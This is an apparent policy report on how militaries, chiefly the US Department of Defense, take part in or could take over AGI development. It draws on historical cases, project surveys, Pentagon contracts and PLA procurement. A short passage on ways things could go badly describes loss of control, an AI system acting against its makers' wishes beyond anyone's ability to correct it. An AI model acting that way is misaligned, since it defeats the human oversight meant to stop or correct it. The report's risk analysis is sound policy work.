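# The Military's Part in Developing Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether Outreach Could Change It

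## What does it mean for a military to have a part in building AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most kinds of intellectual work. Private companies lead the attempt to build it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI train some of the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. Such companies are usually called frontier developers. Militaries are involved because they buy these models, because governments hold legal powers over the companies that make them, and because AGI could also plan military campaigns, break into networks and help design weapons.

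A military organisation includes the armed forces, the defence ministry above them and the ministry's research agencies. Intelligence agencies and private contractors work closely with these but are separate bodies. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, whose defence ministry is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), treats that name as a secondary title based on an executive order of September 2025. Formally changing the name would require an act of Congress.

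### What counts as AGI

RAND, a US research organisation, and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers on the AGI race and let the authors choose their own definitions of AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the definitions describe a system that performs valuable or important tasks at least as well as a person, across a broad range of work and with some autonomy.

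People can disagree about each part of that core. "As well as a person" may mean as well as an average worker or as well as the best specialist. The tasks may be everything people do for pay, or only what they can do at a computer, in which case AGI could arrive before robots can do physical work such as fixing a pipe. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a commercial standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Several contributors to the RAND volume instead describe states competing for an undefined weapon capability that AGI would make possible. An official with that weapon in mind could sincerely deny that a ministry has an AGI programme, even if the ministry funds general research that a company would count as a step towards AGI.

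Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that academia and industry normally use the word for hypothetical future systems. But by then the US government was using nearly the same word for something much more ordinary.

### "Super intelligence" as an official word

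On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that on 29 September he signed an order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

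Trump's order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gave the new term "super intelligence" the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. Software that forecasts when a truck will need a new gearbox can therefore count as super intelligence. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, a deadline that fell at the end of November, so the official meaning may still change.

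The two senses came into conflict almost immediately. The day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were in the news for a proposal to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a ban on one type of AI, but in the president's usage the same words would ban all AI. The confusion could spread to company filings. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make his term mandatory, although neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

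The armed forces adopted the new wording during October. The Navy extended it to operation orders, war-game documents and reports to Congress (Simkins, *A 'super' rebrand*, 2026). The Marine Corps told its personnel that SI covers the same technologies as before, and that the rules on security, purchasing and responsible use do not change with the name (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

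On 13 November, the Department of Defense renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office, but the work described for the office does not include training a frontier model. A newcomer could easily mistake it for an AGI programme, especially since its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke in the announcement of harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The same announcement gives the office's job as putting tools in the hands of troops, and its existing programmes continue. These include the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and battlefield intelligence built by the contractor Palantir, and the War Data Platform, for which the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order in July. That order covers data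 operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

Outsiders can see less of the office than before. Its new website names only Stanley and his deputy, and the department's spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven when Vincent asked. A secret project is always possible, but the renaming is not evidence of one.

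The "Super Intelligence Force" is a different kind of body, a task force for coordinating federal efforts. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### Using AI and shaping it

Most military spending on AI goes toward using it. The Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems in fiscal 2026, a budget line that includes unmanned aircraft, according to MeriTalk. Before it was renamed, the CDAO described a project with US Indo-Pacific Command to field AI agents that help with targeting. Whether a machine should help choose targets is a serious question with a large literature, but it is separate from whether a military influences the development of AGI.

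Roughly, a military has a part in building AGI if its actions change what general-purpose models aim to do, when they arrive, who controls them or which checks they pass. A ministry that persuades a developer to train a model under different rules meets this test. A drone that recognises tanks does not, because it leaves frontier models unchanged. The distinction isn't sharp, since a large enough order for such drones can change a company's plans for its general-purpose models.

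Such influence has to act on the process of training a model. A developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. The weights fit on ordinary storage, and whoever copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Developers shape the model's aims by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing the aims into the weights line by line, and then test the result. Alignment is the work of making the system pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations that no test covered.

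### Five degrees of involvement

A military is least involved when it is only a customer. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'* reports that, according to a defence official, the department wanted the companies' talent as well as their technology. Working with that talent can give a customer some influence over what is developed. Still, the developer decides what to train next, and the customer's main leverage is the threat to take its money elsewhere.

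A military can also take part earlier, by funding research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies for speculative work that they might not finance alone. A funder chooses which questions get studied, so its money can lead to more work on verifying a model's behaviour or more on autonomous planning. When the department reorganised its technology bodies in January 2026, its release, reposted by Military Online (2026), listed DARPA separately from the office that later took the "super intelligence" name. A search for military funding of AGI research therefore needs to cover more than the renamed office, though DARPA's existence does not by itself prove that it funds AGI.

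A provider of security protects the developer's buildings, networks and weights. In June 2026, Trump moved the federal government partway towards this role with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order made it policy to work with the private sector on hardening information systems, and to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. That policy covers the whole government. A military version might put cyber units on a developer's network and require security clearances for the developer's staff. The protector formally has no say over what the model is for, but if it controls access, it also controls which outside testers get in.

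A supervisor can give developers orders. President Biden took a step in this direction with an executive order in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to make developers of the largest models report on their training, protection of model weights and safety tests. The reports were for the Commerce Department, a civilian ministry, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A defence ministry would be a supervisor in the full sense if it received such reports and could halt or redirect a project because of them.

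The last role is the owner, which employs or commands the people who build the system. A national AGI project is a single programme that a government directs, whether or not its military leads it. Several writers have called for one, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. But government involvement alone does not show that a military owns an AGI project. For example, Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the stated purpose of speeding up science in fields such as materials, semiconductors and energy. He told the Department of Energy to identify computing resources for it, including supercomputers at the national laboratories and cloud services for training AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The department in charge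 is civilian, although it also looks after the country's nuclear warheads.

The powers that go with each role look roughly like this:

| Role | Goals | Speed | Secrecy | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chooses products and asks for features | Can reward an early release | Controls its own data and deployments | Can demand tests before it accepts a product |
| Research funder | Chooses which questions get money | Can hasten work that companies neglect | Can attach conditions on publication | Can pay for new test methods |
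| Provider of security | No formal say | Can slow work through access rules | Decides who may reach the weights | Can admit or exclude outside testers |
| Supervisor | Can require or forbid capabilities | Can halt, delay or hurry a project | Can compel reports and restrict publication | Can set the tests and the pass mark |
| Owner | Sets them | Sets budget and schedule | Can classify the whole project | Decides what to test and whether outsiders may check |

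A military can hold several of these roles at once, and the roles have no fixed order of influence. A customer that supplies a third of a company's revenue may have more influence over its plans than a guard with full access to its data centre. It is also hard to predict from a ministry's formal powers how it would use them. A supervisor could order six more months of testing or order the company to skip it.

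Its choice between the two would depend partly on race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work because each fears that another will finish first. Governments already talk about AI as a race. Trump opened the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) by declaring that America is in a race for dominance in AI development. Miles Brundage, in his paper for the RAND volume, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she sees the main danger as a long period when no state knows how far its rivals have got.

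### Three ways it could go badly

People who call AGI dangerous may have quite different disasters in mind, and a military's involvement bears on each of them differently.

Loss of control means that the system acts against the wishes of everyone, including its makers, and no one can stop or correct it. This is a failure of alignment and can happen without an enemy's involvement. It could start in a company's data centre or a military one, and preventing it requires research and testing, with enough time for both.

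In deliberate misuse, the system helps a user who wants to do harm. Aligning it better with the user's aims does not prevent this, and makes it more useful to a would-be tyrant. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, worries most about individuals and small groups gaining the means to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to run mass campaigns of subversion. Tight control over the weights would keep the system from such people, but it would also leave a very powerful tool with whoever controls the weights, which might be a government willing to use it against its own citizens.

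States could go to war over AGI before anyone has built it. Some strategists fear that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. Fearon doubts that it could overpower a rival with nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without realistic rehearsal, against a defender who can use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. But Karl Mueller, also writing for the RAND volume, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government convinced that its rival would soon be able to launch such a strike might attack first, even if the strike was technically infeasible. Secrecy makes that belief harder to correct, so the measures that protect an AI model's weights from theft can also leave a rival government unsure what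 has been built.

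## How did militaries shape earlier strategic technologies?

The US military took over the project that built the atomic bomb, paid for an early attempt at machine intelligence, and lost control of cryptography. A civilian agency ran the Moon landings. For each case, it helps to ask who had the idea, who paid, who controlled the work, and whether the military ever gained or lost control.

### The Army and the atomic bomb

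The atomic bomb project began with civilians. Scientists raised the alarm in 1939, fearing that Germany might build an atomic weapon, and the early American research came under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian body headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. President Roosevelt approved Army involvement in October 1941, and the Army Corps of Engineers joined the meetings of Bush's uranium section in March 1942. *The Manhattan Project*, a history by F. G. Gosling, says the Corps was brought in because the work needed secrecy and the Corps knew how to build large plants.

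Bush, the civilian who was giving up control, negotiated its transfer to another part of the government. The Corps took over engineering design, procurement and site selection, with $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. The scientists' section kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants, and an Army officer would command the whole project.

The Army was slow at first. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a production site in Tennessee while the scientists pressed him to go ahead. Leslie Groves replaced him as overall head in September 1942 and within two days moved to obtain the site. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, Groves believed the war required scientists to move from laboratory research to production in record time, even if that meant being less cautious than usual. Bush hoped that a new Military Policy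 Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and his own office, would give scientists better access to decisions.

The first estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its peak year it cost about 0.4% of US GDP. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department virtually unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it.

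Most Manhattan Project workers were not scientists. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to trace employment from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in mid-1944. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the bombs were designed, accounted for a couple of thousand at most. The rest mainly built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. So many people quit or lost their jobs that the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that it took roughly half a million people to produce the bombs used in the war.

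Military control of the bomb programme ended soon after the war. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and it took over from the Army's organisation on 1 January 1947, as *The Manhattan District Formed* records. The commission managed military as well as civilian projects, so work on the bomb continued under civilian management.

### Apollo and Strategic Computing

Apollo, run by NASA, is the usual example of a civilian agency managing a project this large. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. It cost about $98 billion in 2008 prices over 14 years, and its annual spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the bomb's. The military still contributed, since Wernher von Braun's rocket team, which developed the Saturn launchers, had worked for the Army before it moved to NASA in 1960.

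In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model for a national AGI programme because it was public and civilian-led, and because its advances in guidance and propulsion served both civilian and military users. Martell's view carries some weight because he was the first head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. But secrecy and military command are separate choices. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, so moving an AGI project to a civilian agency would not by itself remove the pressure to finish first.

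Strategic Computing, a programme that DARPA conceived and managed from 1983 to 1993, is closer to AGI in subject. Universities and companies did much of the research. The planned demonstrations included a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) put the programme's spending at about $100 million a year and describe its goal as what people would now call AGI. They think DARPA had a very primitive idea of what that would take and wrongly believed the problem was ready for a large, concentrated effort.

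Strategic Computing hardly counts as an AGI programme, given how specific its demonstrations were. It also cost only about $1 billion over the whole decade, whereas Levin and Maas estimate that an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020. The programme is good evidence that a military research agency can misjudge the state of the science, but we can infer little from it about what a far larger programme would achieve once the science was ready.

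### The fight over cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, was initially well placed to control cryptography because the government did almost all American research on codes until the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that British government cryptographers had already found the technique in secret and called it "non-secret encryption". Although the British work was classified, Diffie and Hellman found the technique independently.

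Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), describes the NSA's attempts to regain control of cryptography research. The agency first went to the National Science Foundation, the main funder of public research on cryptography, and claimed that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control. When an official challenged the claim, the agency settled for reviewing grant proposals. In 1978 it issued orders under a 1951 law on secret inventions to try to block two patents by outside researchers, but withdrew both orders after public protests.

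In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at its coming symposium might break export law. Leung treats the letter as part of the agency's campaign. But the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that the NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, although some graduate students had their faculty advisers present their papers so that their universities would provide legal backing.

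The agency had more success when it asked for cooperation. In the early 1980s many academics agreed to send it their papers before publication, and it reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them. It also worked through IBM, whose algorithm became the federal Data Encryption Standard in 1977. At the NSA's insistence, IBM shortened the secret key by more than half, which made the code easier to break by trying every key. IBM told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency asked the company not to discuss publicly.

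By the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary users wanted encryption. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave a spare key for law enforcement. Of 320 public comments, 318 were hostile. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 of the devices to start a market, but fewer than 8,000 others were sold.

Export controls lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally only weaker versions abroad, and many sold the weaker version everywhere to avoid maintaining two products. Even the FBI conceded that the controls may have slowed the spread of encryption. But they did not prevent foreign competition. An industry count in the 1990s found 210 cryptographic products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. The Clinton administration relaxed the rules in 1998 and again in 2000.

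### A pattern in three industries

Leung studied whether fights like this follow a pattern in what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and matter greatly for national security. She scored seven candidates on economic value, security relevance and breadth of use, then chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She left out nuclear technology because it scored high on economic value and security relevance but low on breadth, although the bomb is the most common comparison for AGI.

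For each technology, she traced the goals, resources and constraints of the state, firms and researchers through three phases: early promise, commercial spread, and a mature phase of conflict over control. Her main finding is that relations among these actors are somewhat predictable. The state comes to depend on firms for the best technology, and both support research. As the technology matures, the state tries to keep knowledge and products from foreign adversaries, while firms want to sell worldwide. Firms can also face protests from researchers and the public over sales to the military.

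From this she predicted that governments would tighten control over AI with tools such as export controls, that some AI firms would refuse military work while others took it willingly, and that researchers would lose influence. The cryptography case only partly supports the first prediction. The state tried to tighten control, but by 2000 the firms had won much of the argument over exports. Leung developed the model from existing literature and her own intuition, and revised it somewhat as she studied the cases, so its fit with those cases is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

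The four cases told above differ on almost every question:

| Case | Who had the idea | Who paid | Who controlled the work | When control moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Scientists who feared a German bomb | Federal government | A civilian research office, then the Army | To the Army in 1942; to a civilian commission in 1947 |
| Apollo | Civilian government | Congress, through NASA | NASA | No transfer of the programme; an Army rocket team joined NASA in 1960 |
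| Strategic Computing | DARPA | Department of Defense | DARPA | It stayed with DARPA |
| Public cryptography | University researchers, after secret British work | Research grants and companies | Universities and companies, under export limits | Away from the NSA from 1976 |

This table can't be used to estimate the probability that a military will take over AGI. It has only four cases, all from one country, and they are famous because they succeeded spectacularly or caused a public fight. It also omits technologies that a ministry considered taking over but left alone. It does show a range of outcomes: military control has come late and by invitation, it has ended within two years of a war, and a determined agency has failed to keep it.

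### Is AGI "a Manhattan Project away"?

Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for the period in which a government could reach AGI by spending enough money. It begins once researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and can describe the remaining problems well enough for engineers to solve them in a few years with enormous funding. Before then, extra money would help little. Levin and Maas suggest that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into parts.

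They call this divisibility the problem's "surface area". When it is small, progress waits for a few exceptional people to have ideas in the right order. When it is large, thousands of people can work on separate parts at once. Levin and Maas propose six signs that the surface area of AGI has grown:

- Researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to AGI if each were solved.
- They can estimate how performance rises with computing power, data and training time.
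- Progress depends more on equipment than on scarce scientific talent.
- There are several ways around each likely obstacle. The bomb project, for instance, had four processes for making its explosive material under consideration in 1942.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Companies and governments with inside knowledge change their behaviour, for example by seeking far more money.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway most likely still lay ahead. They also took seriously that AI might already be on it and need only larger models, or that no runway would ever appear because AGI would follow suddenly from one last cheap discovery.

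Several of the signs are stronger now. Chessen and Martell describe AI development as following scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to build it. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the race now relies on known mathematics and model designs, and that progress comes from refinement, chips and scale. If so, much of the remaining work is engineering. But Chessen and Martell also want public money for alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in case another approach leads to better AGI. Rival definitions of AGI also make it hard to list all the sub-problems. Even if building capable systems is now mostly engineering, alignment may not be, in which case a sudden surge of funding would speed up capabilities more than alignment.

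Corporate investment is ambiguous evidence that AGI is close, because a developer that raises tens of billions of dollars may believe it is or may only expect to sell a lot of ordinary AI. Levin and Maas took the lack of persistent rumours in 2020 as a sign that no state had begun a secret sprint to build AGI, yet the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people while the leaders of Congress did not know about it. A lack of rumours is therefore weak evidence, even though wartime made secrecy easier and today's AI researchers talk across borders far more.

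A government can also misread these signs and act on the mistake. Levin and Maas argue that once a government thinks "we can sprint", it will assume that its rivals can too, and may start at once, before it is sure that the science is ready. Strategic Computing shows how such a judgement can turn out to be wrong. Levin and Maas reply that even if nine sprints out of ten were premature, the tenth would still matter enormously.

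### What a government would be taking over

In 1942 there was no private atomic industry to take over. The Army built the plants, and the government was the only possible customer. AGI developers already have laboratories, data centres and paying users. Leung observed in 2019 that leading research groups were increasingly in private firms. According to CSIS, xAI has since been building gigawatt-scale power and data centres around Memphis for hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A military that wanted to repeat the 1942 transfer would have to deal with companies that have shareholders and engineers who can resign, rather than with a cooperative civilian office.

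Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would cost more than the private sector could afford. That was reasonable in 2020, when no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, but it no longer holds. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $100 billion today, and note that training a single model might cost that much by 2027. If companies are already sprinting, public money alone would speed up development less than it did in 1942.

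The Army might still have a large supporting job while companies continue to design the models. CSIS proposes that it use reserve units to help build data centres and power plants, and form teams to protect them from spies and cyberattack. Major General Jake Kwon, a co-author, is a serving Army officer, so he probably has an interest in finding work for the Army. Still, the proposal fits the wartime record, in which construction and plant operation took most of the labour.

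### The effect of a civilian market

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. The energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 prices over 35 years, more than either of the others, but has a poorer reputation. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had to serve private buyers, diversify supply and protect the environment, and those aims sometimes conflicted.

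AGI resembles energy more than the bomb, because it has many possible buyers and no agreed end point. This also weakens the case for Apollo as a model, since Chessen and Martell want their programme to spread AI through the economy, improve public services, fund neglected research, build up data and energy supplies, and ease tension with China. A programme with that many aims could easily end up like energy research. A military project might avoid the problem by pursuing one narrow capability, such as breaking into an enemy's networks, but it would not necessarily produce AGI.

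Civilian buyers also give companies an income that no ministry controls, and a reason to resist secrecy when it costs them sales. This is largely why the NSA lost the argument over encryption. Encryption was also harder to control than AI training is. Anyone who read a paper on public-key cryptography could implement the idea on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A government that controls the supply of chips and electricity can therefore slow an AI developer in ways that were not open to the NSA, though this advantage shrinks once someone has copied the finished weights.

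## How much AGI work do militaries do or fund now?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, has twice tried to count every active AGI project in the world, and no other systematic count seems to exist. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, most of them at universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, nine of which had an identifiable connection to a military, mostly through funding for basic research.

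### What the surveys counted

The second survey started from the 2017 list and added searches of Google, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. It also drew on the AGI field's own journal and conference papers and on suggestions from readers. It included projects that were working towards AGI and had shown some public activity in the previous three years, even if only an updated website.

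The rise from 45 projects to 72 mostly reflects better searching. A second look at 2017 with the new methods found that at least 70 projects had been active that year.

They recorded a military connection if a project was part of a military organisation, took military money or worked with a military in any other way, even if the connection was slight or didn't concern AGI. They recorded "no connection" only when they had a clear basis, which they had for two projects. An Icelandic project openly rejected military ties, and the Human Brain Project's European Union funding restricted it to civil purposes. They could not tell for the other 61 projects. The count of nine is therefore a minimum, although they thought many of the 61 probably had no military ties.

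Seven of the nine projects were American. Most were university projects with grants from bodies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, including Soar at the University of Michigan and ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon. Two had done more directly military work. Cyc, run by a Texas company, had analysed terrorism for US defence agencies, and a company spun off from Soar advertised military applications. The two non-American projects were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

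The 2017 list also included a project inside DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. It went quiet after its leader left.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from public information that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They also found that eight of the nine projects with military connections listed advancing knowledge as a goal, and inferred that the projects and their host institutions set the goals, rather than the militaries that funded them. This inference is weaker, because a military can steer a field by choosing which research to fund, even if researchers describe their goals the same way as before.

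### Why the surveys are now out of date

Both surveys relied on published information, and the second searched mainly in English between June and September 2020. They excluded secret programmes. More importantly, they excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless those projects explicitly aimed at AGI. Deep learning produced today's frontier models, but so many groups worked on it that including them all would have made the list unmanageable.

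OpenAI and DeepMind did qualify for the survey, and were already among the four largest projects in 2020. The survey found no military connection for either. Under the same coding rule both would count as connected today, because OpenAI and Google, DeepMind's parent company, have contracts with the Pentagon. The survey is still useful as a baseline. The typical military connection in 2020 was a grant to a professor, and now it is a contract with a company that trains frontier models.

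### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to four frontier developers are worth up to $800 million in total. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) links the work to national security missions, which means adapting models to the Pentagon's needs rather than commissioning a new frontier model.

By May 2026 the department was also arranging for frontier models to run on its classified networks. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) lists eight companies with agreements: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, which won one of the 2025 awards, is not on the list. AI Brief is a news aggregator, so the list may not be exact.

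Most of the department's staff access these models through GenAI.mil, an internal platform that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the official announcement of ChatGPT's addition, along with Grok's, to 31 August, almost seven months later.

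The number of users has risen quickly, but the published figures don't all measure the same thing. About 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform opened. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million "discrete users" in April, which probably means everyone who had logged in at least once. In June, it quoted the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as saying that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gives the same figure for daily users, which is a much stronger claim.

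Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports that GenAI.mil had close to 1.7 million users at the start of July. Fortune (2026) gave the same figure two months later, out of a workforce of 3 million. In late September, Cameron Stanley, the head of the department's AI office, said that up to 2 million people were using the platform each week, according to MeriTalk. The least reliable figure is in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which in February described the platform as used by 3 million people, the size of the whole workforce.

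All these figures are about people using finished models. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says an AI agent that his team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The Army also has a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

### Where buying shades into shaping

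Some of the department's other links to the companies bring it closer to development itself. For example, the US Army gave senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir places in a new unit called Detachment 201. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) take the appointments as a sign of the private sector's growing standing in defence. The appointments could influence either side, since the Army gets advice on technology and the executives learn what the Army wants.

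Militaries can also affect AGI development by testing models. The NSA runs voluntary tests of advanced models under the June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so if the results lead a developer to delay or change a model, the military will have affected frontier development without funding it. For now, developers can decline the tests, and they set their own conditions. For example, OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

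DARPA is the most obvious place to look for military funding of general AI research, given its history with Strategic Computing and its grants to the university projects in the 2020 survey. Its documented work with a frontier developer is more practical, since OpenAI describes a collaboration with DARPA to apply AI to helping cyber defenders. But DARPA funds many universities and firms, so little can be inferred about its overall spending from one company's announcement. Finding out how much general AI research it funds would require going through its grants one by one, looking for work on reasoning, planning or learning that would carry over to general models.

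Stanley's account of the department's approach is consistent with this. In September he said the department wanted to harness American companies' commercial dominance for its own objectives. He also rejected calls to slow AI development, so the department does care how fast frontier AI advances, but it seems to expect companies to advance it.

### How military spending compares with the companies'

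The department's request for autonomy and AI systems in fiscal 2026 was $13.4 billion. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts those four companies' planned capital spending at about $725 billion for the year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

$13.4 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.018,

or less than two dollars of military money for every hundred from the companies.

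Neither figure measures spending on AGI. The military figure is a request to Congress that covers unmanned aircraft as well as software and excludes any classified AI spending. The corporate figure covers long-lived assets such as data centres and their chips. It includes Amazon's warehouses and computing for ordinary cloud customers, but not researchers' salaries. The true ratio for general AI could therefore be quite different, though the military figure would have to be more than fifty times too low to match the corporate one.

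Estimates of worldwide spending are also modest. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The US request for 2026 alone exceeds the 2023 world total, which may reflect rapid growth or only a difference in what the two figures count. What to include in "military AI" is a judgment call, since nearly every new weapon contains some AI.

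The Department of Defense could afford much more AGI work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the president's request for the activities in that bill as $1,072.7 billion. Chessen and Martell estimate that a modern Manhattan Project would cost about $100 billion in a peak year, a little over 9% of that request. Unless Congress added money, spending that much would mean painful cuts to ships, aircraft or pay. But the small share that now goes to AI reflects the government's priorities, which could change if it became convinced AGI was close.

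### The Chinese military's AI activity

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also use commercial models. The best public evidence comes from purchasing notices collected in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) sets out the main ones:

| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
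|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models it could adapt on a military office network |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models | Software writing and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
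| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range that supports "intelligent attack" |

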